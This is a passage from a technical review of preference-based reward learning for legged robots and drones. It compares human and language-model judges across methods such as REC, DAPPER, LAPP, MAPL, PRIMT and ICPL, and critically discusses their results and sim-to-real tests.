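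The formula may be only partly at fault, though. The program picked between a third and half of the pairs (the paper gives both figures) because its reward models disagreed about them, and such pairs are often close. The person also chose the first clip 519 times and the second only 405 times, a bigger imbalance than chance would explain. This could come from habit or from the order in which the program placed older and newer clips.

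In the earlier human tests, agreement ranged from about 60% for the students who taught the Hopper a backflip to 87% for the clearer questions that CLARIFY chose about the Walker. The agreement rate therefore depends as much on the behaviour and the questions as on the judge.

### Rewards with a margin of error

Merk and colleagues also changed Preference PPO, calling the result REC. It trains several reward models and treats each step's reward as uncertain, with an average and a standard deviation taken from their predictions. If two clips have average totals μ₁ and μ₂, and the totals have standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂, the predicted probability that the judge prefers the first is

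P = Φ((μ₁ − μ₂) / √(σ₁² + σ₂²))

Here Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal random number falls below x. If the reward models' predictions for two 50-step clips have a standard deviation of 0.05 at every step, the denominator is 0.5, and a lead of 1 gives a probability of 98%. If the models disagree twice as much, the same lead gives only 84%. An extra term in the loss keeps the average standard deviation near 0.05. Without it, the models could become identical, and even a tiny lead would give a probability close to 100%.

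REC also gives the policy a random bonus that tends to be larger where the reward models disagree, much as RUNE does. Before each refit, it restarts the reward model that did worst at predicting the newest answers.

The team tested these changes one after another on the drone and on DeepMind's Walker. A program gave 1,000 answers per run. Each figure is the best score during training, averaged over three runs, with the standard deviation between runs.

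| Version | Drone | Walker |
|---|---|---|
| PPO with the hand-written reward | 432 ± 191 | 931 ± 12 |
| Preference PPO | 239 ± 158 | 719 ± 9 |
| with uncertain rewards | 281 ± 187 | 778 ± 66 |
| with the bonus as well | 154 ± 174 | 829 ± 56 |
| with restarts as well (REC) | 382 ± 81 | 815 ± 43 |

On the drone, REC reached 88.4% of the score achieved with the hand-written reward, compared with 55.2% for Preference PPO. That gap could be partly luck, because there were three runs and their results varied widely. The Walker result, 88% against 77%, is more reliable. Merk and colleagues list the bonus among the changes that helped most on both tasks, but on the drone it lowered the score until they added the restarts.

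### Clips that people can tell apart

In *DAPPER*, Kadokawa, Frey and colleagues (2025) tried to avoid giving judges pairs they can't rank. They first measured what people can see, using a simulated ANYmal, a four-legged robot. Five participants each answered the same 105 questions, choosing which of two videos was closer to a reference video of the robot walking with its body level and 45 centimetres off the ground. The paper doesn't say whether any of the participants worked on the study.

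When the two candidates were about equally far from the reference, participants couldn't decide between them about 60% of the time, but they could always decide when the difference was large. The answers they did give were right more than 80% of the time at every level of difficulty.

The team built a simulated judge from these results and used it in the main training tests. At its middle setting, this judge answers only if one robot is at least about 17 centimetres closer to the target height than the other, or about 8.5 degrees closer to the target tilt, or some mixture of the two.

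A policy that keeps training tends to produce more of the same movement, so after every ten answers DAPPER starts a new policy from scratch and stores the old one. It also trains a network, the *discriminator*, to predict which pairs the judge will be able to rank. The new policy then learns from

reward = 0.4 × learned preference reward + 0.6 × predicted ease of ranking it against earlier policies

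The judge compares a clip of the new policy with a clip of an earlier one. PB² also trains policies that move differently, but it rewards any difference a classifier can detect, even if a judge couldn't tell which policy is better.

Kadokawa and colleagues report that DAPPER needed about a tenth as many questions as earlier methods. They compared it with PEBBLE, SURF and a version of the 2017 method, running each method five times. With the least discerning judge, removing the ease-of-ranking reward more than tripled the number of questions, and the method that compared clips from a single policy never reached the target posture.

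The judge had less to teach here than in the usual Walker tests. Hand-written constraints already made the robot walk forward at one metre per second without collisions, and the reward model used only a few features the researchers had picked, such as height and tilt. The comparisons taught the robot how to hold its body while walking.

Judges also have to wait between rounds of questions with DAPPER. Each round of ten questions takes 13 to 14 minutes, nearly all of it spent training the new policy, so 300 answers would take almost seven hours. The older method had shorter rounds but needed so many more of them that it took about twice as long in total.

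### The same AI judge, with better questions

Kadokawa and colleagues repeated the posture test with GPT-5 as the judge. For each comparison, the model received three still frames from the reference video and three from each of the two candidates. It estimated the robot's height and tilt in every frame, then applied a statistical test to see whether the candidates really differed. The team added the statistical test because such models rarely choose "can't decide" on their own.

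When the questions came from a single policy, GPT-5 left 47% of the pairs undecided and judged 62% of the rest correctly. The robot learned almost nothing from those answers. With DAPPER's questions, GPT-5 left 24% undecided and judged 85% of the rest correctly, and the robot reached the target posture. Clearer pairs helped GPT-5 much as CLARIFY's had helped people.

### Judging from numbers alone

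In *LAPP*, Jian, Wei and colleagues (2025) used a language model, GPT-4o mini, to compare two stretches of movement by a simulated Unitree Go2, a small four-legged robot. The model receives numerical records instead of pictures. These list the commanded and actual velocities, the height and tilt of the body, and which feet are touching the ground. The prompt describes the task and the style the user wants, such as a bounding gait. It also instructs the model to work out what matters most at the current stage of training, so that early on, the model can rank standing up above lying down.

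The model's answers train a reward model, using only recent comparisons. For gait rhythm and backflips, this reward model looks at the last eight steps, because one moment doesn't reveal a rhythm. The policy then learns from

reward = hand-written reward + β × learned reward

where β is 1 for walking and 50 for the backflip, whose hand-written reward has some large terms. A full training run used about three dollars' worth of language-model answers.

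The robot learned faster with LAPP than with the hand-written reward alone on flat ground, stairs and obstacles. There was little difference on slopes and waves, which are easier. LAPP also changed how the robot walked. The robot took 4.5 steps per second when the request was for quick steps and 1.7 when it was for slow ones. With PPO and the hand-written reward it took 2.8, but that reward does not include rhythm. Eureka, in which a language model writes the reward as code and revises it over several rounds, is a fairer comparison because it can be given the same request. With Eureka, the robot took 3.1 steps per second for the quick request and 2.4 for the slow one.

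For the bounding gait, Jian and colleagues measured how often the two front feet, or the two back feet, failed to touch the ground at the same time. LAPP had the lowest error. This shows that plain language is a convenient way to ask for a gait, though a programmer could also have turned this measure into a reward in one line.

The backflip is harder to put in a formula. With LAPP, the Go2 turned a full 360 degrees and landed, while with PPO and Eureka it turned about 50 degrees on average. To make training easier, all three methods had the robot learn to jump first, start some attempts in mid-air, and weigh less than in the final test. LAPP also failed when its reward model was given only the current step, or was trained on comparisons from the whole run instead of recent ones.

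### Separate questions about speed, stability and smoothness

Without its hand-written reward, LAPP learned no useful policy on any of four terrains in *MAPL*'s tests. The paper suggests that asking for one overall verdict may force the language model to weigh several goals at once, so *MAPL* asks about each goal separately.

GPT-5-mini compares two runs using states sampled evenly from each. Separate prompts cover which run followed the commanded velocity better, which was more stable, and which was smoother. The model answers each prompt several times, and the majority answer is used. The table shows how often these answers matched the expert-designed reward, or the part of it for the goal in question, on 100 pairs of runs.

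| How the model was asked | Overall | Velocity | Stability | Smoothness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One prompt, one verdict | 63% | | | |
| LAPP's prompt, one verdict | 68% | | | |
| One prompt, three verdicts | | 67% | 67% | 98% |
| Three prompts, asked repeatedly | | 88% | 76% | 98% |

LAPP's loss allows for 15% of answers being random, so about 7.5% being wrong. Measured against a hand-written reward, 32% counted as wrong, although some of those pairs were probably near-ties. The drone's human judge agreed with a hand-written reward even less often, which Merk and colleagues blamed on the reward. Neither figure shows whether the judge or the reward was at fault.

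MAPL trains one network with a separate output for each goal and adds the outputs up with hand-chosen weights. On flat ground these are 1.5 for velocity, 1 for stability and 0.1 for smoothness. The weight for smoothness rises to 0.25 on stairs and obstacles. The policy's reward is the change in this combined score:

reward = score now − score one step earlier

If the score rises from 2.0 to 2.3, the robot earns 0.3, and if it then drops to 2.1, the robot loses 0.2. Over an episode without end, these changes add up to

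discounted return = (1 − γ) × (discounted sum of scores) − starting score

Rewarding the robot for changes in its score gives the same best policy as using the score itself as the reward, but cancels the unknown constant that a learned reward can add to every score. If a fall ends the episode, the robot's return is the same as if it had kept its last score forever, so it can't gain by falling just because its scores are negative. In MAPL's tests, using the score itself made training slower and the final policies worse on all four terrains. Switching LAPP or a language-model-written reward to score changes often made training stall or become unstable, so using score changes doesn't make up for a poor score.

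Using all three goals worked nearly twice as well as using the best pair, and robots trained on velocity alone learned almost nothing. However, the prompts specify fairly exactly what the model should look for, including small velocity errors, a steady body height and few stumbles. Much of this is also in the expert reward's ten terms. The user avoids writing and balancing those terms but still has to know what makes a good walk. A language model that wrote reward code from the same descriptions did worse than MAPL, which suggests that the model was better at comparing runs than at choosing the numbers in a formula.

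### Combining text and images

A list of joint angles may not clearly show that a foot has caught on something, and a few still frames can hide a jerky motion. In their conference slides, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) describe language models as good at following how a movement unfolds but prone to missing or inventing key events, and vision models as having roughly the opposite strengths. Their method, *PRIMT*, uses both kinds of model.

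GPT-4o receives the movement as text and, separately, as selected frames. The program picks frames where the robot nearly stops, moves abruptly or begins a new phase, and adds the first and last. It requests each kind of judgment several times, with the clips in random order, and takes the majority answer. The confidence in that answer is usually the average of the model's stated confidence and the majority's share of the votes. If four of five votes agree and the average stated confidence is 0.9, the combined confidence is 0.85.

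Weighted rules then combine the two verdicts. If they agree and at least one is confident, the program uses that answer. If they conflict, it favours the image-based verdict when the clips look very different, and the text-based one when one movement is much jerkier than the other. When neither verdict is confident, it records no preference. The answers train an ordinary reward model, with PEBBLE as the learning algorithm.

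PRIMT also uses the language model to create movement. Before training, the model writes simple control programs, and running them gives the judge better clips to compare than a flailing robot would. Later, the model edits a few time steps of a preferred clip to make it worse, and the reward model learns to give different rewards at the edited steps and the same rewards elsewhere. This directly addresses which steps deserve the credit. The editing method suits a robot arm better than a walking robot, because it leaves the rest of the clip almost unchanged, whereas a bad push-off in walking changes everything that follows.

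Only two of the eight tasks used to test PRIMT involved legs, making DeepMind's Hopper stand and making its Walker walk. Over five runs, PRIMT did better on both than three earlier methods with AI judges. It also beat a version that gave GPT-4o the text and images together. Wang and colleagues tested PRIMT's parts separately only on robot arms, so it isn't clear whether the combined judgments or the extra clips helped the Walker.

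### A language model that rewrites the reward

The AI models described so far replace the human judge. *ICPL* (Yu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) keeps the person and replaces the reward model. GPT-4 reads the simulator's code and a description of the task, then writes six different reward functions. PPO trains a policy on each, and a person watches the six videos and picks the best and the worst. GPT-4 then receives the reward functions used for those two videos, with a record of how their parts changed during training, and writes six new ones. After five rounds, the person picks the best of the five winners.

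Choosing the best of six videos takes five comparisons, and choosing the worst of the rest takes four. Five rounds and the final choice come to

5 × (5 + 4) + 4 = 49 comparisons

Yu and colleagues gave Preference PPO, PEBBLE and SURF between 49 and 15,000 comparisons on the same tasks. A program chose the better clip or video in every case. These are the scores on two walking robots:

| Method | Comparisons | Ant | Humanoid |
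|---|---|---|---|
| Preference PPO | 49 / 1,500 / 15,000 | 0.7 / 4.5 / 4.6 | 0.5 / 1.3 / 1.3 |
| PEBBLE | 49 / 1,500 / 15,000 | 6.0 / 9.4 / 8.5 | 3.7 / 4.1 / 6.2 |
| SURF | 49 / 1,500 / 15,000 | 0.9 / 7.9 / 7.9 | 2.4 / 3.6 / 3.5 |
| Language model without feedback | none | 9.4 | 8.3 |
| ICPL | 49 | 12.0 | 9.2 |

Yu and colleagues conclude that ICPL needs at least 30 times fewer comparisons than the other methods.

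### Is that a fair comparison?

The row without feedback suggests that much of ICPL's lead does not come from comparisons. In that test, the language model wrote 30 reward functions with no feedback on which worked, and the researchers kept the one whose policy scored highest. On the Humanoid, that policy beat PEBBLE, which used 15,000 comparisons. PEBBLE starts with no information about the task, while GPT-4 is given a description of it and was probably trained on a great deal of robotics code. ICPL's 49 comparisons added 2.6 points on the Ant and 0.9 on the Humanoid, and these gains measure the judge's contribution better than the lead over PEBBLE does.

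The scoring also favours ICPL. Each method's reported score is the best of five experiments, but each ICPL experiment trains 30 policies and keeps the best. Yu and colleagues acknowledge this and report that ICPL's average over all rounds is still higher than the other methods' scores. The older methods had one advantage, because the judging program used a more detailed reward for them than for ICPL.

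PEBBLE may also have performed worse than it can. Its score on the Ant fell when it had ten times as many comparisons, so something other than a lack of comparisons was limiting it. On DeepMind's robots, it had matched the results of training on the true reward with far fewer comparisons.

The comparison is still relevant to someone who wants a walking robot and can use a language model, because they can draw on the same knowledge. It is much weaker evidence of which method learns more from each answer. A fairer test would start PEBBLE from a reward written by the same language model and then give both methods the same 49 answers.

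Seven volunteers with no experience of the tasks also compared clips in place of the program. Five of them worked on the existing tasks. When trained on their choices, the Ant scored 11.1, clearly above the 9.4 without feedback, but the Humanoid scored 8.4, almost the same as without feedback. The team left out ANYmal because people couldn't tell from a video whether the robot was following its velocity commands. LAPP and MAPL give their language models those velocities as numbers, so an AI judge has better information than a person on this point.

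The other two volunteers worked on a humanoid that was supposed to jump like a person, a task with no existing reward. Many early policies lifted one leg and pushed off with the other. According to the preprint *ICPL* (2024), a volunteer instead chose a robot that bent both legs but never left the ground, and within a few rounds the humanoid was jumping off both feet. Twenty more volunteers then compared its video with the best one made without feedback, and 17 preferred ICPL's. Because they all voted on the same two videos, the result is clear evidence about that jump but little evidence of how often the method works. The judge also had to wait several hours each round.

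### From the simulator to physical robots

The researchers trained all of these systems' policies in simulation and then ran them on physical robots without further training.

| Study | Source of the comparisons | Physical robot | What it did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merk and colleagues | a program or one person | 220-gram drone | powerloops and a vertical figure of eight |
| Kadokawa and colleagues | a program | ANYmal | walked in a low crawl |
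| Jian and colleagues | GPT-4o mini, plus a hand-written reward | Unitree Go2 | trotted, bounded and climbed stairs |
| Wang and colleagues | GPT-4o | Kinova arm | lifted and stacked blocks |

The tests of MAPL and ICPL all took place in simulation, and LAPP's physical tests didn't include the backflip.

The drone is the only robot in the table that learned from a person's answers. Its figure of eight had no hand-written reward. Every version of the drone's training, including the ordinary Preference PPO, which scored only 55% in simulation, produced a policy that could fly real powerloops. The team flew the best policy from each version, and a version with a low average score could still produce a good policy.

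For the two walking robots, the researchers varied conditions such as friction, the robot's mass and sensor noise during training so that the policies wouldn't depend on one exact simulation. The Go2 then went up and down stairs 17 centimetres high. Policies trained for just as long with PPO or Eureka often stumbled and fell. Since LAPP learns faster on stairs, the PPO and Eureka policies were probably at an earlier stage of learning and might have managed the stairs with more training.
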